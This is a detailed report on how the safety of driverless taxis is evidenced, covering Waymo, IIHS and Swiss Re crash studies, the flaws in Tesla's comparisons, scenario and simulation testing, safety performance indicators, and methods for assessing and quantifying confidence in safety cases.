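Most of the published evidence concerns Waymo, the only US operator that releases detailed mileage. Waymo wrote one of the three main studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, produced another, and the reinsurance company Swiss Re produced the third with Waymo.

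Waymo's published reductions imply that its vehicles had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. They also imply about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 for human drivers, and 80 with an airbag deployment, compared with 437. The table's intervals for Waymo are calculated from these counts and treat the human benchmark as exact. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that about 50 million driverless miles included 64 crashes that people would, or might, have reported to the police.

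| Study | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Reduction, with 95% interval where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Any injury 82% (79 to 85); airbag deployment 82% (77 to 85); serious injury or death 95% (85 to 99) |
| Teoh and colleagues (IIHS) | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | All police-reportable crashes 68% (60 to 75); injury crashes 81% (68 to 89) |
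| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims from human drivers | Property damage 88%; bodily injury 92%; both statistically significant |

The IIHS study is the most valuable check on Waymo's own figures because Waymo cannot control its result, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage. The three researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. In seven of Waymo's 64 crashes, the severity of injuries was unknown or there may have been no injuries. Counting all seven as injury crashes would still leave Waymo's injury rate about 70 per cent below human drivers' rate.

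The study also includes estimates based on too few crashes to be informative. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 3 per cent higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69 because there were only three such crashes. Waymo's longer record is more useful for cyclist crashes, with 9 that caused injury to cyclists compared with the 65 that the benchmark predicts.

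The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404. It counts 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, so these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Usually someone else runs into the Waymo. In the IIHS data, Waymo's vehicles hit another car from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other cars hit them from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure is uncertain enough that there may be no real difference. Even so, it does not support the worry that driverless taxis brake so oddly that other drivers hit them from behind more often than they hit one another.

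Insurance claims don't depend on who calls the police, since a claim requires somebody to ask for money. The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. The reductions in claims shrank only slightly, to 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury, so new equipment does not explain the result. Claims are still an imperfect measure of crashes, because people may be quicker to claim against a large company, or slower to make a doubtful claim against a car covered in cameras.

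### Is the benchmark fair?

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo and IIHS partly address this by taking their benchmarks from the same cities and leaving out freeways. Their results therefore apply to city streets with little snow, and a company planning a freeway service needs other evidence.

Even within those cities, the two studies give different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo puts the rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS at 1.49. In San Francisco the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Unlike IIHS, Waymo both gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars spend most of their time and raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

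The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark, but it remains large with any sensible benchmark from these studies. Without the correction for unreported crashes, a rough calculation puts Waymo's reduction in injury crashes at about 74 per cent instead of 82. A second rough calculation, comparing Waymo's rate of 0.67 with the IIHS figure of 1.49, gives a reduction of 55 per cent. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts even minor alleged injuries for Waymo but only police-reported injuries for the benchmark.

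Some differences in driving conditions remain. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Waymo may drive more on slow streets, where crashes do less damage. Adjusting for this requires knowing how many miles people and Waymo's cars drive at each speed limit. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day either. That probably makes Waymo look worse if its cars do more of their driving late at night, when human crash rates are higher.

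Comparing different units can also produce a large error. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each time one of its own vehicles crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make an average fleet look about 75 per cent worse than human drivers.

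Companies also report different events than drivers do. For most of the period in these studies, federal rules required operators to report any contact that caused or might have caused damage, so IIHS set aside most of the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 791 crashes in the same federal data in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if a scratched sensor is the only damage, so a researcher who used towing to measure severity would count minor crashes as serious.

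Empty cars shift the comparison the other way, because about half of the driverless Waymo vehicles in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang studied the more severe crashes of all US operators and found that 28 per cent of the driverless ones involved an injury, against 66 per cent of human ones. Counting only occupied vehicles raised the driverless share to 44 per cent and closed about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen as much as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore don't explain the reduction in violent collisions, though they may explain some of the reduction in injuries.

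Whether to correct for empty seats depends on what the records are used for. A city that wants fewer injured people can count an empty car as a benefit, provided that the extra trips do not add much traffic, but a passenger deciding whether to get in needs the corrected figure because the car will be occupied during the ride.

### Deaths and software updates

The lack of data on deaths is a serious gap because a fleet with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes probably kills fewer people, but not necessarily. Suppose a hidden defect causes one death every 100 million miles, which is about the US average from all causes. Over that distance, the human benchmark is 21 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo has had about 1. The defect would raise Waymo's count to about 2, so the company could still report 90 per cent fewer serious crashes while its cars killed people about as often as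 the average driver. The safety case therefore needs engineering evidence to argue that no such defect exists.

Pooled records also mix many versions of the software. Waymo combines nearly all its driverless miles because splitting them into smaller groups would make the results less certain, and it notes that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety so far. But a company deciding whether to release new software must judge a version that has driven no miles with passengers.

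Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old software version's driving record carries over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles that the method requires. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. Even at 99 per cent confidence, it needs another 19 million, which could take a small operator years to drive. At 80 per cent confidence, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong engineering evidence about the old version but has only a comparison for the new one. The same arithmetic applies when a company takes unchanged software to a new city.

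A company with a large fleet can at least detect some bad updates quickly. Waymo drove nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, which at its usual rate means two or three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, the company would see about 21 in four weeks instead of the expected 10. Serious crashes are much harder to monitor. The fleet has one every 90 million miles, or about two a year, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years. The company therefore also needs measures that change before anyone is hurt, such as how often its cars brake late.

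### Evidence that arrives after deployment

All these records describe vehicles that were already carrying the public. Kalra accepted this in 2016 when she wrote that "widespread deployment will be the true test". A company with no driverless miles therefore lacks this evidence before it deploys, and it can't substitute Waymo's results, which don't measure the safety of another company's sensors or software. Test miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence than the same number of driverless miles, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the company needs to know about.

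One answer is to start with a small fleet and make stronger claims as its driving record grows. A fleet of 100 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, covers 5 million miles annually. If it has no injury crashes, about two months of driving is enough to show that it causes no more of them than the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about three years without one, and for deaths nearly 60 years without one. The decision to launch therefore has to depend mostly on other parts of the safety case.

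RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) also argues that vehicles improve faster once they are on the road, which is another reason not to delay deployment. This may be right for the technology as a whole, but it gives an assessor no reason to believe that a particular company's first taxi is acceptably safe.

### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's safety statistics for "Full Self-Driving" (Supervised) are an example of a faulty comparison. The product is a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders have cited figures that they say show it is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two objections from researchers. When its system is driving,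 Tesla counts only crashes that set off an airbag, but it compares them with a US rate that includes much milder crashes. It also compares its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many newer safety features.

The first error can create a large apparent difference in safety where none exists. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 1.06 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in their own vehicle. In broadly the same places, IIHS counted 4.06 police-reported crashes of any severity per million miles. Treating these rates as comparable would suggest a nearly fourfold difference in safety, even though both describe human drivers.

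Even a sound comparison would measure the software and the supervising driver together. If the driver catches nine out of ten of the system's dangerous mistakes, removing the driver could lead to ten times as many crashes from those mistakes. Tesla's figures therefore cannot support a claim about driverless operation.

Outsiders can also check much less of Tesla's claims than of Waymo's. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies each crash it counts, so a critic can change the benchmark and redo the calculation. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the crash data behind them. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters. By then, according to Reuters, Tesla had presented the inflated figures to European regulators while seeking approval for the system.

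## Scenario tests, simulation and monitoring in service

Before its first driverless ride, a company can stage a dangerous encounter on a test track or simulate it thousands of times overnight. These scenario tests supply much of the evidence about driving that a safety case needs at launch. Once the fleet carries passengers, the company can check whether its claims based on those tests were right.

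### Deriving the scenarios

ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), sets out a process for scenario tests on limited-access highways, such as motorways. Companies must use it together with ISO 21448. A city taxi company would have to adapt ISO 34502 or use JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022). The third version of these guidelines from the Japanese carmakers' association added ordinary roads.

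Under ISO 34502, the company first sets its test objectives. An objective may limit how often something happens, for example by requiring the perception software to report a wrong object less than once in a given number of hours. It may also compare the system with a model driver, for example by requiring the system to prevent every accident a competent and careful driver would have prevented.

The engineers then use the ODD to describe the situations the taxi could meet, and look for risk factors in them. A risk factor is anything that makes harm more likely or more severe. At the invented taxi company's crossings, a parked van hides children, a dark coat makes them hard to detect, and a wet road lengthens the taxi's stopping distance. ISO's annexes similarly group critical scenarios by whether they concern traffic, perception or vehicle control. Finally, the engineers choose specific tests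 and decide whether to run each one in simulation, on a track or on the road. If the results are poor, they may go back and change the design.

This analysis starts from what can happen on the road and assumes little about how a particular vehicle works, so a regulator can reuse it for different vehicles. For the same reason, it doesn't cover weaknesses specific to one design, such as a detector that fails to detect people wearing yellow. The company has to look for those separately, under ISO 21448.

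### Parameter ranges and reference drivers

The scenario "a child steps out from behind a van" becomes a test only when somebody specifies the taxi's speed, the distance at which the child comes into view, the child's speed, the grip of the road and the amount of light. Ten values for each would give 100,000 combinations.

Engineers can take the range for each number from traffic recordings, if they have recorded enough traffic. Even if each of the five ranges includes 99 per cent of what happens on the street, about 5 per cent of real encounters fall outside at least one range, assuming the five numbers vary independently. These may include the most dangerous encounters, such as a child running at full speed. But very wide ranges fill the test suite with collisions that no driver could avoid.

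The company therefore needs a rule for which collisions count against the taxi. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver for this purpose. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in front of a real driver. It replaced the driver's braking in each event with the models' responses. The recordings came from SHRP2, a US study of more than 3,000 volunteers who drove instrumented cars on public roads.

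The "competent and careful driver model" starts to react when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It cannot brake for another 1.15 seconds, and then brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. It generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the events. The "Fuzzy Safety Model" brakes in proportion to the danger. It generally braked much earlier than the real drivers, and Olleja and colleagues consider it overly careful.

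A short delay in braking can determine whether a car crashes. Suppose a car cuts in 12 metres ahead, travelling 8 metres per second slower. In the slower model, the driver starts braking after 1.15 seconds, when the gap has shrunk to 2.8 metres. Slowing to the other car's speed takes about 6.5 metres of gap, so the cars collide. A person who brakes equally hard after half a second still has 8 metres and avoids the crash. An assessor who relied on the slower model would call the crash unpreventable and not count it against an automated system.

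The experiment is slightly biased against the models because it includes only events in which people avoided a crash, and even a realistic model driver might crash in a few of them. But Olleja and colleagues found no earlier test of these models on crashes or near-crashes, a serious omission because the models help define what a careful driver can prevent. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo fitted its own reference driver to data on human driving.

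### Coverage

Coverage measures how fully the tests represent the ODD. ASAM's *Coverage*, part of a standard language for describing scenarios, gives the example of a car that cuts in and slows down. The tests should include cut-ins from both sides and by every kind of vehicle, and a company might require at least 50 trials of each combination of side and vehicle type.

A coverage figure means little unless coverage is defined. In the example of the child and the van, ten well-chosen tests can include every value of every parameter once, so the company could report 100 per cent coverage. Including every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, and every combination takes 100,000. According to *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), scenario coverage alone may miss dependencies among the vehicle's components and the factors in its ODD. For example,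 a taxi might handle rain or darkness alone but fail when it meets both, because wet asphalt reflects headlights into its camera.

UN Regulation No. 185 requires the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of reasonable coverage, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software. Assessors consider simulation, track and road tests together, so a company can fill a gap in one with results from another. A mileage total alone would not be enough, but road tests are one of the three sources, so Foretellix goes too far in concluding that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence".

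### Why 10,000 passes may mean little

Even complete coverage does not give a failure rate. Suppose the taxi passes all 10,000 of its pedestrian tests. In 9,900 of them an adult crosses in plain view, and in 100 a child steps out from behind a van at night. If the taxi never fails with the adults but has a 1 per cent chance of braking late in each test with a child, it still has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test.

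How much this matters depends on how often the fleet meets such a child. With the same test score, its taxis will brake late about ten times a year in a district with 1,000 such encounters a year, and about 200 times in a district with 20,000.

Knowing the frequencies also helps the company decide what to test. If it can accept at most one late stop a year, the failure rate has to be below one in 1,000 in the quieter district and one in 20,000 in the busier one. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3,000 trials with children for the quieter district and 60,000 for the busier one, all without a failure. The 9,900 tests with adults don't count towards either total. The trials also have to vary as real encounters do, because repeating an identical simulation adds no information after the first run.

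de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, call the likelihood of encountering a scenario its "exposure". They treat it separately from coverage and from criticality, which measures how dangerous a scenario is. A taxi that fails 500 of 10,000 tests may be safer than one that passes them all, if its developers deliberately chose rarer and harder scenarios.

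### When a simulation is credible

Most of those trials would have to run in simulation. They support a claim about how the vehicle behaves on the street only if the simulator resembles the street closely enough, and the company has to show this by testing the simulator.

The company can run the same scenarios on the track and in the simulator and compare the results one by one, because an average can hide errors. If the simulated taxi stops 1 metre too early in half the runs and 1 metre too late in the other half, the average error is zero. The acceptable error depends on the claim. The taxi stops in 9.5 metres, so an error of 0.3 metres doesn't affect whether it hits a child who appears 12 metres ahead, but it could if the child appears 9.7 metres ahead. The comparison should use runs that the developers did not use to tune the simulator. Track tests lack real traffic, so the company needs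 road recordings to check, for example, whether simulated pedestrians hesitate at the kerb as often as real ones.

Every simulator leaves things out, and the company has to state what. A simulator that gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects can test whether the taxi brakes in time, but not whether it detects the child. In the simulations by Olleja and colleagues, the car that cut in kept to its recorded path whatever the model driver did, whereas a real driver might have swerved back. That simplification is reasonable for comparing when two drivers brake, but less so for predicting how many crashes would occur. Scenario files can also contain errors. De Gelder and colleagues note that a file can comply with a standard format and still describe two vehicles driving through each other.

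The company also has to control its tool versions. If it validated version 8 of the simulator but ran the 60,000 trials on version 9, which models tyre grip differently, it has to repeat the relevant comparisons before relying on the trials. Its records should identify the versions of the simulator, the scenario and the driving software used for every result.

The UN rules require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A June 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) added a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the software connected to it). Assessors must verify that the tests are suitable evidence for the safety case, as Foretellix explains, and may run confirmatory tests. A proposed explanation of the rules, summarised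 by GlobalAutoRegs, allows virtual confirmatory tests within the toolchain's capabilities, including tests at the edge of the ODD or outside it. In October 2026 the European Commission still listed the generation of evidence among the items that need more work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Lagging indicators record harm, such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators record possible precursors to harm, such as near misses and risky driving.

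For example, the taxi company might claim that its taxis leave cyclists at least 1 metre of space in all but one of every 1,000 passes. In the first month the taxis pass 5,000 cyclists, so the claim allows about five close passes. Seven would be only weak evidence against the claim, because a fleet that just met it would record seven or more in about a quarter of such months. But if the fleet records 19, the claim is almost certainly false, since a fleet that just met it would record that many or more only about once in 700,000 such months. Even if nobody has been injured, the broader claim that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk to cyclists has lost part of its support, and the company has to act.

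Meeting the threshold would not prove that cyclists are safe, because a taxi could give them plenty of room on the road and then let a passenger open a door into their path. The company can also use indicators to check its assumptions. For example, it assumed that the city keeps the street lamps at crossings working, and it can use the taxis' cameras to measure the light there each night.

*In use monitoring of AVs*, a report by the British transport research organisation TRL, recommends using both leading and lagging indicators. Leading indicators produce much more data, but TRL says their correlation with risk has yet to be established and cannot be known before deployment.

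### What the SHRP2 analysis shows

The European Commission tested several possible indicators on recordings of human driving. Its October 2026 analysis, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used a SHRP2 dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. Time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, scored 0.832.

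These numbers mean that if one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, distance headway would rank the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so both indicators provide information about danger.

Crashes are so rare that an alarm based on either indicator would still be false nearly every time. An indicator with an area of 0.883 might catch 80 per cent of crashes and also flag 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 contains a crash, 10 million stretches contain 100 crashes. The alarm would catch 80 of them and go off about 2 million times during normal driving, so only about one alarm in 25,000 would correspond to a crash.

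Distinguishing crashes from normal driving is also easier than predicting harm. The gap always shrinks to zero in a rear-end crash, so a short gap just before impact partly describes the crash itself. If fleets or software versions with more short gaps in one month injured more people in later months, that would be evidence that short gaps predict harm.

The SHRP2 drivers were also human, and an automated system that reacts faster may be able to follow another car more closely at the same risk. It may also keep a safe distance from the car ahead but still hit a pedestrian it failed to detect. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to other datasets and to field data. For now, a company can use headway measurements to check a claim about headway, but has little basis for converting them into an expected number of injuries.

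### Revising the case after an incident or an update

Suppose a child on a scooter comes into view 12 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 25 km/h. The software mistakes the child for a cyclist who will turn and ride along the road, and it starts braking after 0.9 seconds instead of 0.5. The taxi needs 12.3 metres to stop, so it hits the scooter at about 5 km/h, without injuring the child.

The company saves the recordings and notes the software version. It then limits its taxis to 20 km/h beside parked vans, which lets them stop in about 9 metres even with the longer delay. It also looks for claims in the safety case that the collision may contradict. If the claim is that the taxi stops short of any child who appears 12 metres ahead, a single collision refutes it. If the claim allows one failure in 10,000 encounters, the company has to search its recordings for other late stops to tell whether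 the claim still holds.

It also has to find out why its tests missed the problem. The scenario list included pedestrians and cyclists but no children on scooters, so even 100 per cent coverage of the list would have missed them. The engineers add scooters and estimate from recordings how often they appear. They then vary the speed, angle and light in simulation to see how far the weakness extends. ISO notes that varying known hazardous scenarios can also reveal unknown ones. The engineers should also check for similar omissions, such as people on skateboards.

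The company then retrains the detector. The new version may recognise scooters but be worse at something else, so the company has to decide which existing evidence still applies.

| Evidence | After the detector's retraining |
|---|---|
| Wet-road brake tests | Still valid if the brakes are unchanged |
| 600 night runs with the dummy | Repeat them, or justify a smaller sample |
| Simulated encounters that include perception | Repeat them with the new version |
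| Validation of the simulated camera images | Check again, because the new detector may respond differently to artificial images |
| Speed records from crossings | Check that the new detector has not changed how the taxi approaches |

With an end-to-end model, less of the old evidence remains valid. The company also needs separate indicator counts for the new version, since thousands of good passes by the old version could hide a few bad passes by the new one. It can release the update to a small part of the fleet first, and lift the 20 km/h limit once the new evidence supports the revised claims and an assessor has reviewed them.

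This requires knowing which software each taxi is running. In September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The safety case may need revising even when the taxi stays the same. If the city introduces a scooter-hire scheme, the fleet's encounters with scooters might rise from 500 a year to 5,000. If the taxis still stopped late in one in 1,000 encounters, late stops would rise from one every two years to five a year.

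## How assessors test a safety argument

When the taxi company submits its revised safety case, the assessor reviews the engineers' work instead of repeating it. Bloomfield and Rushby add in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that assessors may commission independent analyses, which can produce new evidence and lead the developer to revise the case.

The structure is the quickest part to check. Every branch has to end in evidence, a declared assumption or a doubt the company has openly accepted, and software can find most of the branches that don't.

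Tracing the evidence takes longer. The assessor might start from the claim that the taxi begins braking within half a second, trace it to the 600 night runs with the dummy, and ask for the original logs. If the company made 640 runs and discarded 40 as invalid, the assessor needs to know who discarded them and whether that person had already seen the results. If ten of the discarded runs were genuine late stops, the taxi failed in about one run in 60.

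For each assumption, the assessor asks what would happen if it were false and who would notice. If a street lamp fails at a crossing, the taxis' cameras can detect the change that night. But if the depot stops measuring tyre tread, people may not find out until a taxi skids. The assessor should spend the most time on assumptions that can fail dangerously without anyone noticing.

### Looking for defeaters

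*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt, which the braking claim can illustrate:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a street recording shows a taxi braking late for a child.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The clock in the test logger may be wrong by up to 0.2 seconds.
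- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. The dummy always stood upright, but children also crouch.

The company has to change the taxi or the claim to address the late stop, and run more tests to address the crouching child. The clock error may not matter, because at 25 km/h an extra 0.2 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance, and the taxi had 2.5 metres to spare.

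The company should record why it dismissed the clock error, because otherwise nobody is likely to reconsider the error if the company later raises the speed limit beside parked vans to 27 km/h. At that speed, the taxi will stop in 10.8 metres with an accurate clock but may need 12.3 metres with the error, which is too far for a child who appears at 12 metres.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that developers usually record defeaters, or doubts about a safety argument, inconsistently. They warn that this could let a company game an audit, for example by listing 200 trivial doubts and refuting them all to look rigorous. Their proposed card has 16 criteria, including who found the defeater and how, which version it concerns, why the company dismissed it, what risk remains and what should trigger a new review. The card also preserves rejected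 arguments, which a later reviewer may find as useful as the accepted ones. They have applied it to two example systems but have not yet tested whether it helps reviewers.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, of the consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, have built a method around the search for defeaters. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask for stricter reasoning than most safety cases contain. Sub-claims should entail the claim above them, not just strongly support it as in ordinary practice, and the safety case's author has to state any extra condition this requires as a "side-claim" with its own support.

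When the taxi company divides its argument by hazard, for example, the side-claim is that it has found all the hazards and considered them in combination. A muddy lens in low sun would be a defeater to that claim. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, so uncertainty remains, but the assessor now has a specific claim to test.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask whether a piece of evidence could distinguish a true claim from a false one. One measure they recommend compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

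[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose a good pedestrian detector has a 99 per cent chance of passing an easy daylight test and a poor one has a 90 per cent chance. A pass scores only 0.05. If the chances on a hard night test are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, a pass scores 0.8. Passing the night test is much stronger evidence, even though a good detector is more likely to fail it than the daylight test. For most purposes, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" to such numbers.

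Work on a safety case stops when the case is "indefeasible", meaning the people responsible are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They may accept small doubts but must consider how these add up. For instance, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool may be tolerable even if 100 would not be.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence in a system requires a nearly complete understanding of how it works. They wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. This requirement is very hard to meet for a driverless car, and nobody has that understanding of an end-to-end driving model.

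Chen and colleagues nevertheless applied Assurance 2.0 to such a model, the AV2.0 system of the British company Wayve, where one of them works. They divided the safety case into requirements, testing and operation, then into 15 stages of work. Each stage has ten subcases, which cover the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and how the company measures the quality of each. That makes at least 150 subcases, and the paper presents three groups of them.

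The result is orderly but mostly a process argument. For example, to support the claim that suitable people test the system, the company supplies their CVs and a report that checks their qualifications. An assessor could confirm all this without learning how the car responds to a child on a scooter. The published worksheets have columns for claims, evidence and checks on the evidence, but none for defeaters, which are the main point of Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues concede that their qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence.

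### Putting a number on confidence

The person who signs off a vehicle may want to know how confident the assessor is. Suppose the top claim needs five sub-claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If each sub-claim needs five independent claims, each held at 95 per cent, the probability that all 25 are true is about 28 per cent. Multiplying confidences in this way would give every large safety case a very low figure.

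Sub-claims are rarely independent, because the same tools, people and test sites produce the evidence for many of them. For example, all five sub-claims might depend on one logging tool. The assessor is 96 per cent confident that the tool works and, if it does, 99 per cent confident of each sub-claim. If it doesn't, the assessor treats all five as false. Confidence in each sub-claim is still 95 per cent (0.96 × 0.99), but confidence in all five is now 91 per cent (0.96 × 0.99⁵). An assessor who does not know how the doubts are related can say only that confidence in all five is between 75 and 95 per cent. It would be more useful to check the logging tool than to refine this calculation.

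Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, choose the formula for combining confidence in sub-claims according to the role the sub-claims play in the argument. They no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use. The table shows the results of four of their formulas for three sub-claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence.

| Role of the sub-claims | Calculation | Result |
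|---|---|---|
| All must hold; relation between the doubts unknown | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 100% | At least 55% |
| All must hold; doubts independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important share of the concerns | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Multiply the doubts, then subtract from 100% | 99.7% |

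The choice of formula therefore matters far more than whether the assessor enters 85 or 90 per cent for a sub-claim. The method can also give odd answers. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by their 90 per cent confidence that the two are diverse enough, and get 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the confidence from testing alone, even though the analysis found nothing wrong, so the figure makes sense only as a cautious lower limit.

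A Bayesian network represents dependence in a diagram. Each node is an uncertain fact, and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Bloomfield and Rushby use one to examine software tests whose "oracle", the means of judging whether a result is right, comes from the same specification as the software. With their chosen probabilities, which they acknowledge are invented, incorrect software still passes 33 per cent of the time. This falls to 13 per cent if the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test. By varying the probabilities, an assessor can see that the oracle deserves attention.

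Dempster-Shafer theory lets the assessor leave part of a judgement open, for example by assigning 70 per cent to "true", 10 per cent to "false" and 20 per cent to neither because the evidence is thin. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that the theory's original rule for combining opinions can fail badly when people disagree. Suppose one engineer is 99 per cent sure that the camera caused a late stop and gives the brakes 1 per cent. Another is 99 per cent sure that the planning software caused it and also gives the brakes 1 per cent. Combining their opinions under this rule makes the brakes the cause with complete certainty, because they are the only cause that both engineers consider possible. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules but have not agreed on one.

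Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for NASA. They took many of the inventors' own examples, changed the inputs and got implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these counterexamples:

- Many strong sub-claims can hide a weak one. If 19 are at 99 per cent and one is at 10 per cent, a simple average is still about 95 per cent.
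- The result can depend on how the author divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the author splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9.
- An essential claim may hardly count. In one method, cutting confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent.

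Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters. An assessor would already have rejected an argument with a claim at 10 per cent, let alone 0.01. This answers the extreme cases but is less convincing for a claim at 80 per cent, which an assessor might accept as true and an average might then conceal. They also say, rightly, that nobody should keep 95 per cent confidence in each tenth of a test campaign, but the formula does not prevent this error, so the assessor has to notice it.

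### Updating confidence while the vehicle drives

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuously revising the confidence values in a safety argument while the system runs. Subjective logic, like Dempster-Shafer theory, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), so uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

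One example is a detector for traffic cones. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.58 per cent. A monitor then examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame. If one of the ten frames is a violation, adding the counts would lower belief only to 95.55 per cent, because the old tests far outnumber the new failure. The proposed method adds the new evidence and then moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations, so that confidence falls at once and recovers slowly.

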